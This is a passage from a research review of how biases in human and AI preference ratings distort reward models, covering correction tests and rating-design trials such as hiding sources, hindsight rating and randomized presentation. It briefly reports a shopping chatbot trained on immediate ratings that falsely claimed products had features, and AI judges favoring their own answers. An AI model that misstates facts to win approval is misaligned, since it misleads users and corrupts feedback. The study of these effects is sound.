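Fixed tests can still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a common benchmark had a rank correlation with performance of 0.75 in best-of-N selection and 0.61 in reinforcement learning. A fixed test can help developers choose which corrections to try, but it can't confirm that a correction worked.

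### Testing what the correction does to answers

To tell the four outcomes apart, developers can train one chatbot with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare what the chatbots write. Developers need to measure true quality and every irrelevant feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough. As an approximation that takes less compute, developers can use best-of-N selection with each reward.

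The researchers used best-of-N to test Huang and colleagues' calibration. A small chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the highest-scoring answer, with and without calibration. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but raised it slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same prompt. Three of the five reward models switched from giving higher scores to longer answers to giving higher scores to shorter ones.

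This can happen because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose recipe requests get long answers with high scores, while trivia questions get short answers with low scores. A correction based on a curve fitted to all these answers subtracts points for length, even if length doesn't affect how the reward model scores answers to the same recipe request. The corrected reward model then favors shorter recipes. Training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, so developers need to measure the bias among those answers.

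Calibration had mixed effects on quality. The selected AlpacaEval answers were slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for one. On school mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's selections that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method by Fein and colleagues weakened the same-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five reward models and improved the selected answers for four of them.

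Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the loss appeared only in the new tests. Another 12 reported better answers after training or selection but did not adequately track other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting answers.

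The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on two chatbots from different model families. These checks can rule out substitution only among the features that developers measure. Quality also has to be measured independently of the reward, because a judge that favors confident answers, as the reward model does, could rate a chatbot as better when it is only more confident.

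## Trials of ways to collect preferences

Developers can also try to reduce bias earlier, when they collect the votes, by changing how raters see or hear the answers, who the raters are, or which questions are on the form. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Some trials used AI judges instead of people, and others used driving videos or simple games instead of chatbot answers.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
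|---|---|---|
| Hiding the source | Reputation and "human" or "AI" labels | Tested with people and AI judges |
| Equalizing timing, loudness and formatting | Streaming, volume, bold text | In use or proposed |
| Rating in the modality of use | Different preferences in text and speech | Tested with people |
| Pairwise or pointwise ratings | Cues that answers share, or contrasts between them | Tested with people and AI judges |
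| Rewording the question, training raters | Unclear criteria | Tested with people on a simple game |
| Separate criteria with separate raters | Halo effect | Proposed |
| Showing raters what the system can do | Wrong beliefs about the system | Tested with people on driving videos |
| Checking before judging | Confident or friendly delivery | Tested on related tasks |
| Rating after the consequences | Promises that sound good at first | Trained on AI ratings, tested with people |
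| Expert raters | Cues that stand in for knowledge | Compared with lay raters |
| Filtering inconsistent raters | Unstable judgments | Reanalysis of existing data |
| Randomized presentation | Any cue that software can switch on or off | Effects estimated, correction proposed |

### Why more raters do not remove a shared bias

The simplest way to improve ratings is to average more of them. If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

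reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the text experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, r was 0.24. Three raters would raise this to 0.49, nine to 0.74 and a hundred to 0.97.

Averaging ratings cancels out the raters' individual quirks, but not a bias they all share. If nine people each give an answer 6 extra points for a pleasant voice, their average is also 6 points higher.

A bias that raters share can make their ratings look more reliable. Suppose differences in quality contribute 24 units of variance to the scores, while chance and differences between raters contribute 76, giving a reliability of 0.24. If a random half of the answers are given a voice that raises every rater's score by 6 points, this adds 9 units of variance on which the raters agree, and the measured reliability rises to about 0.30.

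| Average of nine raters | No voice bonus | Voice bonus on half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Even with an unlimited number of raters, the correlation with quality would not exceed 0.85. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel is measuring quality.

### Hiding the source and equalizing delivery

Hiding a model's name takes almost no effort and prevents its reputation from influencing raters' votes. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping author labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. AI judges can react more strongly. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, false model names shifted preference scores by up to 50 points.

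A model's style can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges, which ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judges favored their own answers in both cases, slightly more when the names were hidden. People who use one chatbot every day might also recognize its style, though this test did not include people.

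Equalizing delivery can reduce bias because a cue mostly cancels out when both answers share it. On Compar:IA, for example, replayed answers lost votes to streamed ones, but neither answer had an advantage when both were replayed. An arena could wait to show the answers until both are complete. Visitors would then have to wait for the slower model, and their votes would no longer reflect its slowness.

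Software can easily match the loudness of two clips. The case for doing so is plausible, but the evidence is thin because Huo and colleagues tested people on only a few loudness pairs. Removing bold text is just as easy. Removing lists is riskier because instructions may need numbered steps to be usable.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used several such controls together. More than 1,900 raters made over 120,000 comparisons of text-to-speech programs in ten Indian languages. They heard anonymous clips in random order, and each clip was complete before playback began. The researchers matched voices by gender where a program offered a choice, and they screened and trained the raters. The project shows that these controls are practical on a large scale, but it had no comparison group without them, so it can't show how much bias they removed.

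### Rating in the modality of use

Raters can listen to answers that users will hear. Broukhim and colleagues found that the effect of listening on preferences varied by prompt.

An audio trial took 136 seconds on average and a text trial took 79, so raters would need about 72% more time to make the same number of judgments from audio. Both groups found the task about equally difficult.

The prompts came from PRISM, whose participants had rated the answers in their own text conversations. On average, the participants' scores were within half a point of the outside readers' scores but 7.3 points below the listeners'. In this comparison, the average score depended more on whether raters read or listened than on whether they had taken part in the conversation.

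The researchers suggest saving money by using AI ratings to decide which pairs most need human raters. GPT-4o's scores differed from people's average scores by about 12 points in audio and 14 in text, so replacing human ratings with them would be risky.

### Pairwise or pointwise ratings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and direct choices between answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. They converted the scores into winners and ties, then compared the results with people's direct choices on 500 pairs.

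| Scores compared with direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers emphasize that the formats disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. Raters also disagree within a single format. When the researchers compared one rater's direct choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit where only one side declared a tie. Agreement between the two formats comes to 63.1% under the same scoring. This rough comparison gives little reason to think that changing the format matters more than changing the rater.

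The rating format can still affect which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the answers selected by the model trained on pairwise choices won 45.1% of the time, and those selected by the model trained on scores won 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the two methods did about equally well.

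Whether pairwise comparison or absolute scoring better limits presentation effects depends on the cue. Pairwise comparison cancels the effect of a voice that both answers share, but it puts differences in formatting or speed side by side. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that distracting features flipped about 35% of AI judges' pairwise preferences but only 9% of their absolute scores.

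Human experts tend to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports this for five experts judging paintings, across all 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. However, raters who share a bias will also agree more. Comparisons can also take more work, because five answers need five scores but have ten possible pairings.

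### Rewording the question and training raters

Raters who are asked which answer is "better" can each decide what that means. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether training people or changing the question would make them apply a chosen standard. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. The two standards tested were the points gained along the path and how close the vehicle's decisions came to the best possible ones.

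In the training experiment, ten people per group learned to calculate one of these measures and practiced with feedback. Both trained groups followed their standard significantly more closely than an untrained group did. The researchers then repeated the training with new participants, who judged a different game afterwards. Training on points carried over to the new game, but training on decision quality did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since participants trained on decision quality, the harder standard, reported more difficulty focusing.

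Rewording the question had weaker effects, with nine or ten people per group:

- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how closely people followed the decision standard.
- In a version of the game with random events, another wording moved choices significantly toward a standard that the researchers had not intended.

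The reward model trained on choices from the group that had learned to count points did comparatively poorly, even though that group followed the standard more closely.

A developer who wants accuracy labels could ask raters, "Which answer contains fewer false claims?" This adds no expense, but the game experiments don't show that it would make raters ignore a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but the raters still marked off-topic answers as less factual.

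### Separate criteria with separate raters

To limit the halo effect, developers could ask one group of raters about accuracy and another about tone. No rater could then adjust an accuracy score to match a tone score. But the accuracy group would still notice the tone, so the measure works best if that group also gets a plain version of the answer.

Anand and colleagues had each rater make an overall choice, which the software locked, and then compare the same two clips on six criteria, such as expressiveness and noise. Locking stops raters from revising the overall choice, but they can still choose criteria scores that justify it. A program predicted the overall choice from the six criteria scores with 86.1% accuracy in languages it had not trained on. One would expect this result whether raters weighed six separate impressions or let one general impression influence all six scores.

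A trial could distinguish these explanations by having some raters judge every criterion and others only one. If scores on the different criteria correlate much more strongly in the first group, the shared form is probably responsible. The main drawback of this method is that each clip needs several times as many listeners, because each criterion has a separate panel.

### Showing raters what the system can do

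Raters may also judge an answer by what they expect of the system that produced it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 people and a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster and one more cautious clip in each pair.

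People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would lean more toward caution about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

Many participants failed the quality checks, leaving only 46 per group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. These filters came after the videos, so the videos may have influenced whose answers remained. The crash may also have made danger more vivid without changing what people believed about this car. Participants who saw the crash did write more critically about the car's skills, but they wrote this just after watching it.

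Taking a system's limits into account isn't necessarily a bias. A clumsy car, for example, shouldn't learn to take a fast route along a cliff. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that sometimes moved at random, and they varied how often the simulated raters expected random moves. Accurate expectations usually produced the best agent. But when 10% of moves were random, raters who expected none produced a better agent than raters with accurate expectations (an average return of 3.11 against 1.47).

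They recommend telling raters about known limitations or regularly showing them what the current system does. The examples have to be representative, since showing only successes would manipulate the ratings. This takes little extra work, as developers only need to run the current model and save some of its output. For chatbots, this might teach raters how often a confident answer is wrong, but the driving experiment didn't test that.

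### Checking facts before judging

A rater who has checked an answer has less need to rely on its tone. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted false health advice less after clicking a button to verify it. But raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors despite being told to check.

The design of the checking task can affect which errors people report. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people review ten figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

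Participants who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. So the extra work made people more reluctant to report errors without making them less accurate overall. A rating form that asks for evidence only when someone reports an error may have the same effect. Asking for evidence with either verdict would remove the incentive to avoid reporting errors, but it would mean more work for everyone.

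A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. Knowledge seemed to matter more, since people caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognize. People with less favorable attitudes toward AI were also more accurate. Everyone had the source table, so the experiment shows how the design of a checking task affects results, not how much checking weakens the influence of a confident tone.

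### Rating after the consequences

People who rate advice immediately have to predict how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated the consequences before asking for a rating. A simulated customer talked to a shopping chatbot, chose a product, and rated the service after a language model supplied the outcome. The outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating could not improve the outcome.

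Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer and generated the training ratings. The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Each person had to find a product with a required feature and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase had it. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
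|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product, while buying nothing scored 0. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before learning the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference between them.

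The trial doesn't separate the effect of delivery from that of content, because the chatbot trained on immediate ratings sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked. Collecting ratings after the outcome is known should also help with the bias toward a confident tone, since people mark down confident witnesses once they learn of a mistake. The method needs an outcome that someone can simulate or observe, which is available for shopping but may not be for a poem or a comforting message.

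### Expert and consistent raters

Experts can check content that lay raters have to take on trust, and they also seem to apply different standards. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers gave more credit for good intentions than for the content of the message.

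*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares judgments of emotional support. Two experts agreed closely on how well replies soothed the user (0.80) and less closely on endorsement (0.40). The figures for pairs of lay raters were 0.27 and 0.08, but they were calculated with a different statistic, so they aren't directly comparable. Experts may also agree because they learned the same rules. Expertise doesn't protect against every cue, since the self-described art experts in Kruger's experiment were as influenced by claimed hours of work as novices were. Experts are also expensive and may prefer jargon that ordinary users can't follow.

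Another approach is to keep only consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

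The change is large, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better. A person who rates everything near 100 will look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Filtering could therefore favor strict raters as well as careful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

Filtering also doesn't remove a stable presentation bias, because a rater who always picks the more confident answer is consistent. To detect this bias, developers could show a rater the same pair twice, with the confident wording on a different answer each time.

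Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every item would be too expensive and suggest repeating a small subset. Repeating one item in twenty would raise the cost by 5%. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't avoid this cost by screening people in advance. Developers also need to know which judgments came from the same person. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters.

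### Randomizing presentation and subtracting its effect

Instead of removing a cue, developers can vary it at random and measure its influence:

1. For each comparison, software draws at random which answer gets the cue, such as an expressive voice.
2. It saves the result of the draw with the vote.
3. Different raters judge the same two answers, with the cue on one answer for some raters and on the other for the rest.
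4. Developers estimate β from the difference between the two sets of votes and subtract it.

Suppose answer A wins 70% of votes when only A has the expressive voice, and 50% when only B has it. In the Bradley–Terry formula, Δquality + β is 0.85 and Δquality − β is 0, so Δquality and β are both 0.42. A would win about 60% of votes if the voices were the same. To train a reward model, developers would include β·Δcue while fitting the formula to the votes, then leave that term out when scoring answers.

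For two equally good answers, about 1,500 decisive votes would estimate β to within 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points of the vote. A busy site could collect that many for a single cue. Developers would need more votes when β varies with the content, as the effect of listening did in Broukhim and colleagues' study. Subtracting an average would then correct some votes too much and others too little, so they would need separate estimates for different kinds of prompt.

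The random draw helps even without the subtraction. It makes the cue independent of the text, so the cue's remaining effect is mostly noise, and a reward model can't learn to favor a writing style just because it usually came with a pleasant voice.

Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order of their answers in this way, which let them estimate the advantage of appearing second. The replay draw on Compar:IA did something similar by accident. The method works well for voices, delays, bold text and other features that software can switch on or off. It works less well for confident wording, because someone has to rewrite the answer and check that its claims haven't changed. Randomizing the name of the author would mean deceiving some raters.

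### When a cue is worth keeping

Removing a cue from the ratings can also remove information developers need. If raters hear every answer in the same flat voice, developers can't tell from their votes which voice listeners would enjoy. Anand and colleagues found that expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted which speech program people preferred, so equalizing expressiveness would have hidden one of the main differences between the programs.

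Developers could instead collect one label for accuracy, with the answers presented plainly and in the same way, and another for satisfaction, with the answers presented as they would be in the product. They would then have to decide openly how much each label counts, whereas with a single vote for the "better" answer, that weighting depends on the raters' habits. Collecting both labels requires a second set of ratings.

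Collecting two labels doesn't settle what to do when a cue both pleases and misleads people. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people chose a chatbot's wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges helped people answer correctly but made them less keen to use the system. Developers could ask for the satisfaction rating again after telling people which answers were right. If people still prefer the warm version, they probably value the warmth itself, but if the preference disappears, it probably depended on believing the warm answer was correct.
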